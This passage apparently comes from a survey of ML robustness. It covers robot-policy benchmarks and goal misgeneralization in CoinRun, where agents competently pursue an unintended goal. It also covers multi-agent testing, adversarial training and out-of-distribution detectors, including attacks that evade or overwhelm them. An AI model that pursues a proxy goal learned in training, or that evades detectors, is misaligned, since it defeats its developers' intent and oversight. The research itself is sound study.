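The three policies score within 3 points of one another on the standard test, but differ by up to 55 points after a camera change. Part of OpenVLA-OFT's advantage comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which the test does not move. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of trials with a changed viewpoint. OpenVLA-OFT's 59.7% therefore measures how well it works when one of its two cameras has moved.

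OpenVLA-OFT's tolerance of new wording is also less impressive than it looks, because a paraphrase can't affect a policy that doesn't use the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, the model's success on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the policies tended to carry out the original task.

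Combined changes also did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. A policy that succeeds in every trial under normal conditions, 80% of trials with a new camera position and 60% with new lighting would succeed in 48% with both changes if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues consistently found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded less often than this kind of calculation predicts, so tests of single changes can make a policy look better prepared for a real room than it is.

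They then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success under changes to the robot's starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Like the results of web-trained models on ImageNet-C, these results are weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because the same procedure generated the training variations and the test. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official protocol for the benchmark's 10,030 task variants allows training only on standard LIBERO recordings.

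Newer policies do better overall, but still unevenly across types of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all variants, with 96.2% when the robot's starting pose changes, 60.9% when the camera changes and 58.4% when the layout changes. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses 1.6 points when the lighting changes and 78.8 when the camera moves.

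Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, includes two especially hard changes. One swaps the positions of objects, and the other requires a different task in the same scene. The results for π0 and PatchWAM are from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), which introduced PatchWAM. The other two rows are from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026).

| Policy | Objects look different | New wording | Positions swapped | Different task |
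|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| PatchWAM | 80.8% | 96.8% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Reasoning model | 60.2% | 73.3% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

On average, the reasoning model leads π0.5 by only 62.1% to 53.3%, but it is more consistent. It does moderately well on all four changes, whereas π0.5 nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, depending on the change. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) also reports progress on the two hard changes, with an average of 45.0% against 11.0% for π0.5 and 0.3% for π0.

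Zhou and colleagues blame memorisation. When they removed the bottle from the scene, a policy still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made nearly the same movements as before. Memorisation fits π0's results well, explaining both its high scores and its zeros.

π0 keeps a 70.4% success rate when the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus but falls to 0.0% when positions change in LIBERO-PRO, though the two tests differ. LIBERO-Plus mixes small displacements with trials that only add irrelevant objects, and the added objects hardly affect π0. LIBERO-PRO's leaderboard uses position swaps, which have no adjustable size, and *RageVLA* (2026) notes that the release contains another position test that the leaderboard leaves out. π0 could therefore be called robust to layout changes on LIBERO-Plus but not on LIBERO-PRO.

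### Competent, but at the wrong thing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In a capability failure, the policy no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it still acts competently, but as if it were maximizing a different reward from the one used in training. For example, a robot asked for tomato sauce might successfully pick up the soup instead.

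The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually without getting the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the agent could not have learned from the reward which one its developers meant.

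Return alone can't separate the two failures. Suppose two agents each play 100 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 59 | 59 |
| Dies or gets stuck | 41 | 0 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 0 | 41 |

Agents A and B have the same return. Agent A heads for the coin but needs more practice with monsters. Agent B otherwise plays perfectly but runs past any coin that isn't in its way, and more practice on the original levels would only make it better at running right. A tester has to count these two kinds of failure separately, as Langosco and colleagues did, and also needs to know how often an agent would hit the coin by accident.

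An agent can get the coin surprisingly often by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the standard way and found that it got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. The gap is too large to be chance, but the agent could simply be better at avoiding monsters rather than at seeking the coin. Recordings support this, since in one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it, so they may not have ignored it completely.

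Armstrong and colleagues raised the figure to 71.70% with a proprietary method from Aligned AI, Armstrong's employer. The method produces two candidate rewards that both fit the training data, and a person chooses between them. More varied training also helps. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation, as an agent trained to find cheese near one corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

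This resembles the X-ray classifier that detected a chest tube instead of a collapsed lung. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, but argue that a policy's knowledge of how its environment works can be separated from whether it pursues the right outcome there. They formally test whether the policy's behaviour is more probable under a model of agents that pursue some reward than under a model of policies without one. If it is, and the return is low, they call the failure goal misgeneralization. They calculated these probabilities for a simple gridworld. For the games, they proposed a plausible wrong goal and checked whether the behaviour matched it.

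That check can leave room for interpretation. When the robot reaches for the place where a bottle used to be, one could say that it is competently pursuing the goal "close the gripper here", or that it can't locate bottles. The distinction is more convincing in CoinRun, where every level has new obstacles, so the agent can't just replay a fixed sequence of movements. It also matters more as policies become more capable, because a competent policy with the wrong goal can do damage that an incompetent one couldn't.

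### Unfamiliar partners

A policy that works with other agents can also face unfamiliar situations because of how those agents behave. Suppose ten pairs of delivery robots train separately to pass each other in a narrow corridor. Five pairs learn to keep left, five learn to keep right, and every pair passes without a collision. Each robot shares its rule with only four of the nine other pairs. If it meets a robot from a randomly chosen other pair, its success rate therefore falls from 100% to 44%, even though the corridor is the same and both robots are competent.

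An unfamiliar partner is the multi-agent form of an out-of-population input. For a robot, it also changes the transition dynamics, because the result of the robot's action depends on what the partner does. The partner doesn't have to be hostile, unlike the opponents that researchers trained to beat Go programs.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a test for this. Each test scenario combines a "substrate", the physical environment with its rules, and a background population of pre-trained agents. As *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains, the agents under test, called the focal population, train in the substrate but never meet the background agents. Testers then put the two populations together and score the focal agents without further training. Because the focal agents already know the substrate, a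 fall in their score is probably due to the unfamiliar agents rather than the environment.

In the corridor example, the background population would be robots from the other pairs, and the test would reveal a weakness that did not show in the perfect training score. Leibo and colleagues found such weaknesses when they applied standard training methods to their scenarios. Because one agent's behaviour is part of another's environment, they could train the background agents with reinforcement learning, which reduced the human work needed to build over 80 scenarios. The scenarios include sharing resources, dividing up tasks and returning favours.

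The number of partner populations limits what we can conclude from a good score, however many episodes the agents play, just as the number of hospitals limits what we can conclude from external validation. *RPM* (2022), for example, tests its method on six substrates with one scenario from each.

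## Whether robustness to one condition carries over to another

A robot that cooperates well with unfamiliar partners can still fail when someone moves its camera. People often call a system "robust" without naming a condition, which makes sense only if success under one condition predicts success under the others. Wibowo and colleagues' grid experiments give some reason to doubt that it does, since no reinforcement-learning method was best under every shift. Researchers have more evidence on classifiers and detectors, usually for two conditions at a time.

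### Worst-case changes and random noise

In one case, robustness carries over by definition. If no change up to a given size can alter the label a model gives an image, then no random change up to that size can alter it either. Accuracy under random changes is therefore at least as high as robust accuracy with the same limit.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ input values has an $\ell_2$ length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so robustness to every change of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5 covers noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps out of 255. Ordinary networks already withstand much more noise than this. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues note in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) that most networks in practical use give the wrong label only when the noise has a very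 large variance, although a tiny change in the right direction fools them.

As with the earlier linear classifier, random changes mostly cancel. If the boundary between two labels is flat near an image and lies at a distance $r$, the shortest change that crosses it has length $r$, while random noise needs a length of about $r\sqrt{d}$ for a 16% chance of crossing. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this noise would be about 55 times as long as the shortest change.

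Passing a noise test is therefore evidence of resistance to attacks only if the attacks are much smaller than the noise. Randomized smoothing relies on this. In the earlier example, a 90% vote under noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 certified that no change up to a length of 0.64 would alter the majority vote. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, the noise would have a length of about 28. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, not to the classifier's answer on a single noisy copy.

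### Artificial and natural shifts

Robustness to artificial blur does not logically imply robustness to photographs from a new source, or the reverse, because neither set of changes contains the other. Taori and colleagues therefore looked for a connection empirically. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 kinds of artificial corruption, several attacks and seven natural shifts. For 86 of the models, developers had used some technique meant to improve robustness.

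A model's effective robustness is how much its accuracy after a shift exceeds what its original accuracy predicts. Across the models compared, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. For attacks, the correlation was −0.05, which is practically zero.

Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes or Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly than most with robustness to newly collected datasets. But training on brightness changes or blur did not make models substantially more robust to those datasets. A developer could perhaps use such a test to choose between existing models, but not as a guide to training a better one.

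Whether adversarial training helps with natural distribution shift depends on the shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than a comparable model without adversarial training. On video frames, adversarial training usually lowered accuracy.

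These models date from 2020 or earlier, but newer results are also mixed. Fei and colleagues trained a robot policy on variations that included camera changes and new starting poses, but the training helped much more with the camera changes. The old comparison is hard to repeat for web-trained image models because their training data already contain blurred and noisy pictures.

### How adversarial training can encourage shortcuts

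Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. The chest tube in X-rays of collapsed lungs is an example of such a feature. One might expect the opposite result, because several researchers had blamed spurious features for models' vulnerability to attacks.

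Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number $y$ as $\langle x, \theta\rangle$, the sum of the inputs multiplied by the weights $\theta$. If an attacker may add any change $\delta$ whose $\ell_p$ norm is at most $\epsilon$, the worst squared error is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(y-\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-\langle x,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

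Adversarial training therefore penalizes $\|\theta\|_q$, and the attacker's limit determines which norm that is. Suppose the lung and the tube each provide one input, and in the training data both inputs always equal $y$. A model can put all its weight on the lung, or half on each. Both versions predict perfectly without an attack. An attack adds the following error:

| Limit on the attack | All weight on the lung | Half on the lung, half on the tube |
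|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ (sum of all changes) | $\epsilon$ | $0.5\epsilon$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\epsilon$ | $0.71\epsilon$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ (largest single change) | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

Using the tube helps under the first two limits because the attacker must divide a fixed budget between two inputs. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change both inputs fully, so using the tube doesn't help unless it is more conspicuous than the lung. If the tube's input equals $3y$, for example, the model needs a weight of only 1/3 on the tube and none on the lung, and the added error falls to $\epsilon/3$. A change too faint to hide a tube may be enough to hide a collapsed lung. But for a patient with a collapsed lung and no tube, a model that divides its weight equally predicts only half the right value, and a model that uses only the tube predicts zero.

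Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks. These classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, and the effect was stronger after training against $\ell_2$ attacks than against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, as the theory suggests. They also found that a spurious correlation in the training data can improve accuracy under attack if it still holds in the test data. A hospital that used only patients from the original hospitals to test its classifier against attacks could therefore mistake reliance on the tube for an improvement.

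This doesn't happen in every dataset. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers with one reliable feature and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label and how well each feature separated the two classes. To keep the mathematics manageable, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to create attacked data, and trained a second classifier on the attacked data. They then measured accuracy on test data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

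When the spurious feature was easier to read and almost always agreed with the label, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes could reduce that accuracy. The $\ell_\infty$ changes could improve it when the agreement was only moderate, or when the agreement was very strong but the reliable feature was easier to read. Standard adversarial training, which attacks the current classifier at every step, gave similar results.

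The experiments used artificial data with two features, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how separable the features of real images are. A hospital therefore can't use the theory to predict what adversarial training will do to its classifier, but it can test the classifier on images of collapsed lungs without tubes before and after the training.

### Resistance to attacks takes more data

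The number of examples that is enough for ordinary accuracy may be far too small for accuracy under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple problem. Each input has $d$ values, and there are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The inputs follow bell curves around two opposite means:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta^*,\,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d.$$

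If the noise $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single labelled example $(x, y)$ is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error. The learner uses $yx$ as the weights.

To see why attacks change this, take 10,000 values, let each entry of $\theta^*$ be 1 or −1, and set the noise to 4. The weights from one example are mostly noise. But their errors are unrelated to the noise in a new input, so they largely cancel when the classifier adds everything up. The effects of an attack don't cancel. If each value may change by 0.5, the attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' sizes, including the part of each weight that is pure error. Averaging several examples reduces that part:

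| Examples averaged | Average score for the right class | Reduction by the attack | Inputs mislabelled under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,500 | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 9,000 | About 12% |
| 9 | 10,000 | 6,700 | Under 0.1% |

Without an attack, the classifier makes almost no mistakes in any of the three rows. The number of examples needed to resist an attack of fixed size $\epsilon$ grows with the number of input values $d$, and $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough, up to a constant factor. With 100 times as many input values, and noise that grows as the theorem allows, a learner needs ten times as many examples to resist the attack, while one example is still enough without it.

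No learning algorithm can avoid needing most of these extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every algorithm fails with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, again up to a constant. The best estimates of the two class means from the examples are some vector $\bar z$ and its opposite $-\bar z$. If the examples are few and noisy, every entry of $\bar z$ is small, so the attacker is allowed to subtract $\bar z$ from every input of the first class and add it to every input of the second. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples, so no classifier trained on them can do better than guessing.

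That attack uses one fixed change per class and doesn't depend on the classifier, so the result also applies to the most damaging small distribution shift, even if nobody adapts the shift to a particular model. But a new scanner is very unlikely to produce exactly that shift, so the theorem gives no reason to think that robustness to ordinary scanner changes needs as much data.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. If every input value is either −1 or 1, a classifier can round each value before using it, which undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Adding such a step greatly reduced the data needed for MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. X-rays are presumably more like CIFAR-10, because shades of grey matter in them.

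On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack. On new images it was about 87% accurate without an attack but only 47% accurate with one, so it mostly failed to generalize. Later defences have done much better on CIFAR-10. On over 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. A learning curve for ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many images a hospital needs if it expects attacks. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), which restates the theorem, adds that robust models also seem to need many more parameters.

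### Detectors that expect one kind of surprise

A detector could in principle compensate for a classifier's narrow robustness by passing all unusual inputs to a person. The BROAD benchmark, from *Expecting The Unexpected*, tests whether detectors notice five kinds of unusual input. Ordinary ImageNet photographs serve as the insiders, and 12 other datasets cover the five kinds:

- photographs of new classes;
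- images altered by two kinds of attack;
- pictures from two image generators;
- photographs with strong blur, noise, snow or brightness changes;
- photographs that show at least two ImageNet classes, such as a knife next to a hat.

The last kind is easy to overlook. A system that screens for dangerous objects might label the picture "hat" and let the knife through.

The benchmark compared 17 existing detectors on two networks. The table gives AUROC on the better of the two, a vision transformer, for four existing detectors and a new combination.

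| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Generated images | Corruptions | Several labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.6% | 58.5% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| Energy score | 95.5% | 59.7% | 65.9% | 83.8% | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 74.8% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 63.4% | 77.6% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 95.6% | 26.1% | 73.8% |
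| Combination of eight scores | 95.0% | 82.7% | 78.5% | 92.8% | 73.3% | 84.4% |

The Mahalanobis detector that uses all layers is the best of the 17 on attacks and corruptions, but far worse than guessing on photographs with several labels, because it usually rates them as more typical than ordinary ImageNet photographs. A detector's ranking also depends on the network: the last-layer version has the best average of the existing detectors on the transformer, but the third-worst on ResNet-50.

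The combination learns which sets of eight scores are normal for correctly labelled insiders, then flags unusual sets. It needs no outsiders for training, and it performs much more evenly across kinds of input. But it rarely beats the best single detector for a given kind, and the full version can take almost 14 times as much computation as running the classifier. A smaller version with five scores adds at most about a quarter to the classifier's computation and averages 82.7% on the transformer.

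Missing an unusual input isn't always harmful, because the classifier may still label it correctly. The attack column counts every altered image as one to detect, even when the classifier gets it right. *Expecting The Unexpected* also scored the detectors on the classifier's mistakes alone, and found that their relative performance was much the same.

The attacks in BROAD target the classifier, but an attacker who knows about the detector can target that instead. The attacker can raise the score of an out-of-population input until the detector accepts it, or lower the score of an in-population input until the detector rejects it. The second kind of attack could overwhelm a hospital's radiologists with false alarms. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) report in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that leading detectors are highly susceptible to such attacks.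 They also report that ODIN and PRO, two detectors that alter the input before scoring it, each resist only one of the two kinds of attack.

Their own detector, ROSS, scores many noisy copies of an input. Let $m$ be the median score and $s$ the typical distance of the scores from it. Let $t$ be a threshold that 95% of insiders' medians exceed. The final score is

$$\min(t,m)+\max(0,\,m-t)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{s}\Big),$$

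where $\lambda$ sets how much stability counts. With $t=2$, $\lambda=1$ and a median of 5, an input with stable scores ($s=0.5$) gets 11, while one with unstable scores ($s=3$) gets 6. Outsiders' scores tend to be less stable, so this helps to separate them from insiders with the same median. The threshold prevents the detector from rewarding an input whose scores are consistently low.

ROSS resists attacks in both directions and beats earlier methods by up to 40 points of AUROC, although changing the amount of noise trades performance without attacks against performance under attack. Stoica and colleagues attribute this resistance partly to the score not relying on gradients. That argument is weak by itself, because defences that merely hide the gradient have often failed, and an attacker could estimate a useful direction by averaging over many noisy copies.

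### One kind of shift per paper

Many claims of robustness rest on a single kind of test. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* reviews work on probes that predict when a language model's answers are unreliable. Of 16 papers published since 2024, 13 tested probes on data unlike their training data, and no two of these used the same combination of datasets. The review's text gives the share that tested only one kind of shift as 54%, but its table lists 6 of the 13, or 46%, so the two figures may have been swapped. None of the 13 covered all three kinds of shift that the review distinguishes.

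The three kinds differ in what the probe learns from. It may train on a mixture of many other datasets, on a single other dataset for the same task, or only on datasets for different tasks. The review's own experiments show that this can matter a lot. One method, HUQ-SATMD, combines a probe with the probability that the language model gave its own answer. It was tested with one Llama model on questions with short answers, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. After training on the mixture, it scored 0.59, slightly better than its 0.58 on familiar data, so this test alone would suggest that the method is robust. After training on a single dataset for the same task, it scored −0.14.

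The answer's probability alone scored the same 0.57 in all of these tests because it needs no training, so there is no training data for the test data to differ from. It scored −0.01 on longer answers, which makes this another case where immunity to one kind of change is little evidence of immunity to another.

### The case for scale

The best argument for general robustness is that broad training improves several kinds of robustness at once. A larger and more varied training set includes more kinds of people, places and image quality, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar. It also reduces sampling error, and Schmidt and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect better resistance to attacks.

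Taori and colleagues found some support for this. Training on more diverse data was the only technique in their study that improved robustness to several natural shifts. Models trained on extra data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which had gained 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, gained 2.4 and 7.4 on two sets of video frames. It learned partly from labels assigned by an earlier model, a technique that other researchers had found also helps against attacks.

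The image-and-text model CLIP provides stronger evidence. In 2021, OpenAI compared a version of CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet network that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. CLIP scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2, against 64.3% for the ordinary network, and 88.9% on ImageNet-R, against 37.7%. The 51-point gain on ImageNet-R was far larger than any that specialised robustness techniques had achieved on that dataset.

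The amount of training data alone doesn't seem to be the cause. When Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. Removing whole categories didn't change it either. Variety is a more plausible explanation, and it fits CLIP's results, since CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many paintings and cartoons. But if variety is the cause, CLIP may do well on ImageNet-R because its training data included similar renditions. The result is then weak evidence about conditions that are rare on the web, such as the image quality of one hospital's old scanner.

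Increasing scale has improved robustness least against adversaries. Go programs became far better than any person but still lost to an attacker that amateurs can beat. An attacker can succeed by finding just one situation the training data doesn't cover, even if more data has made such situations rarer.
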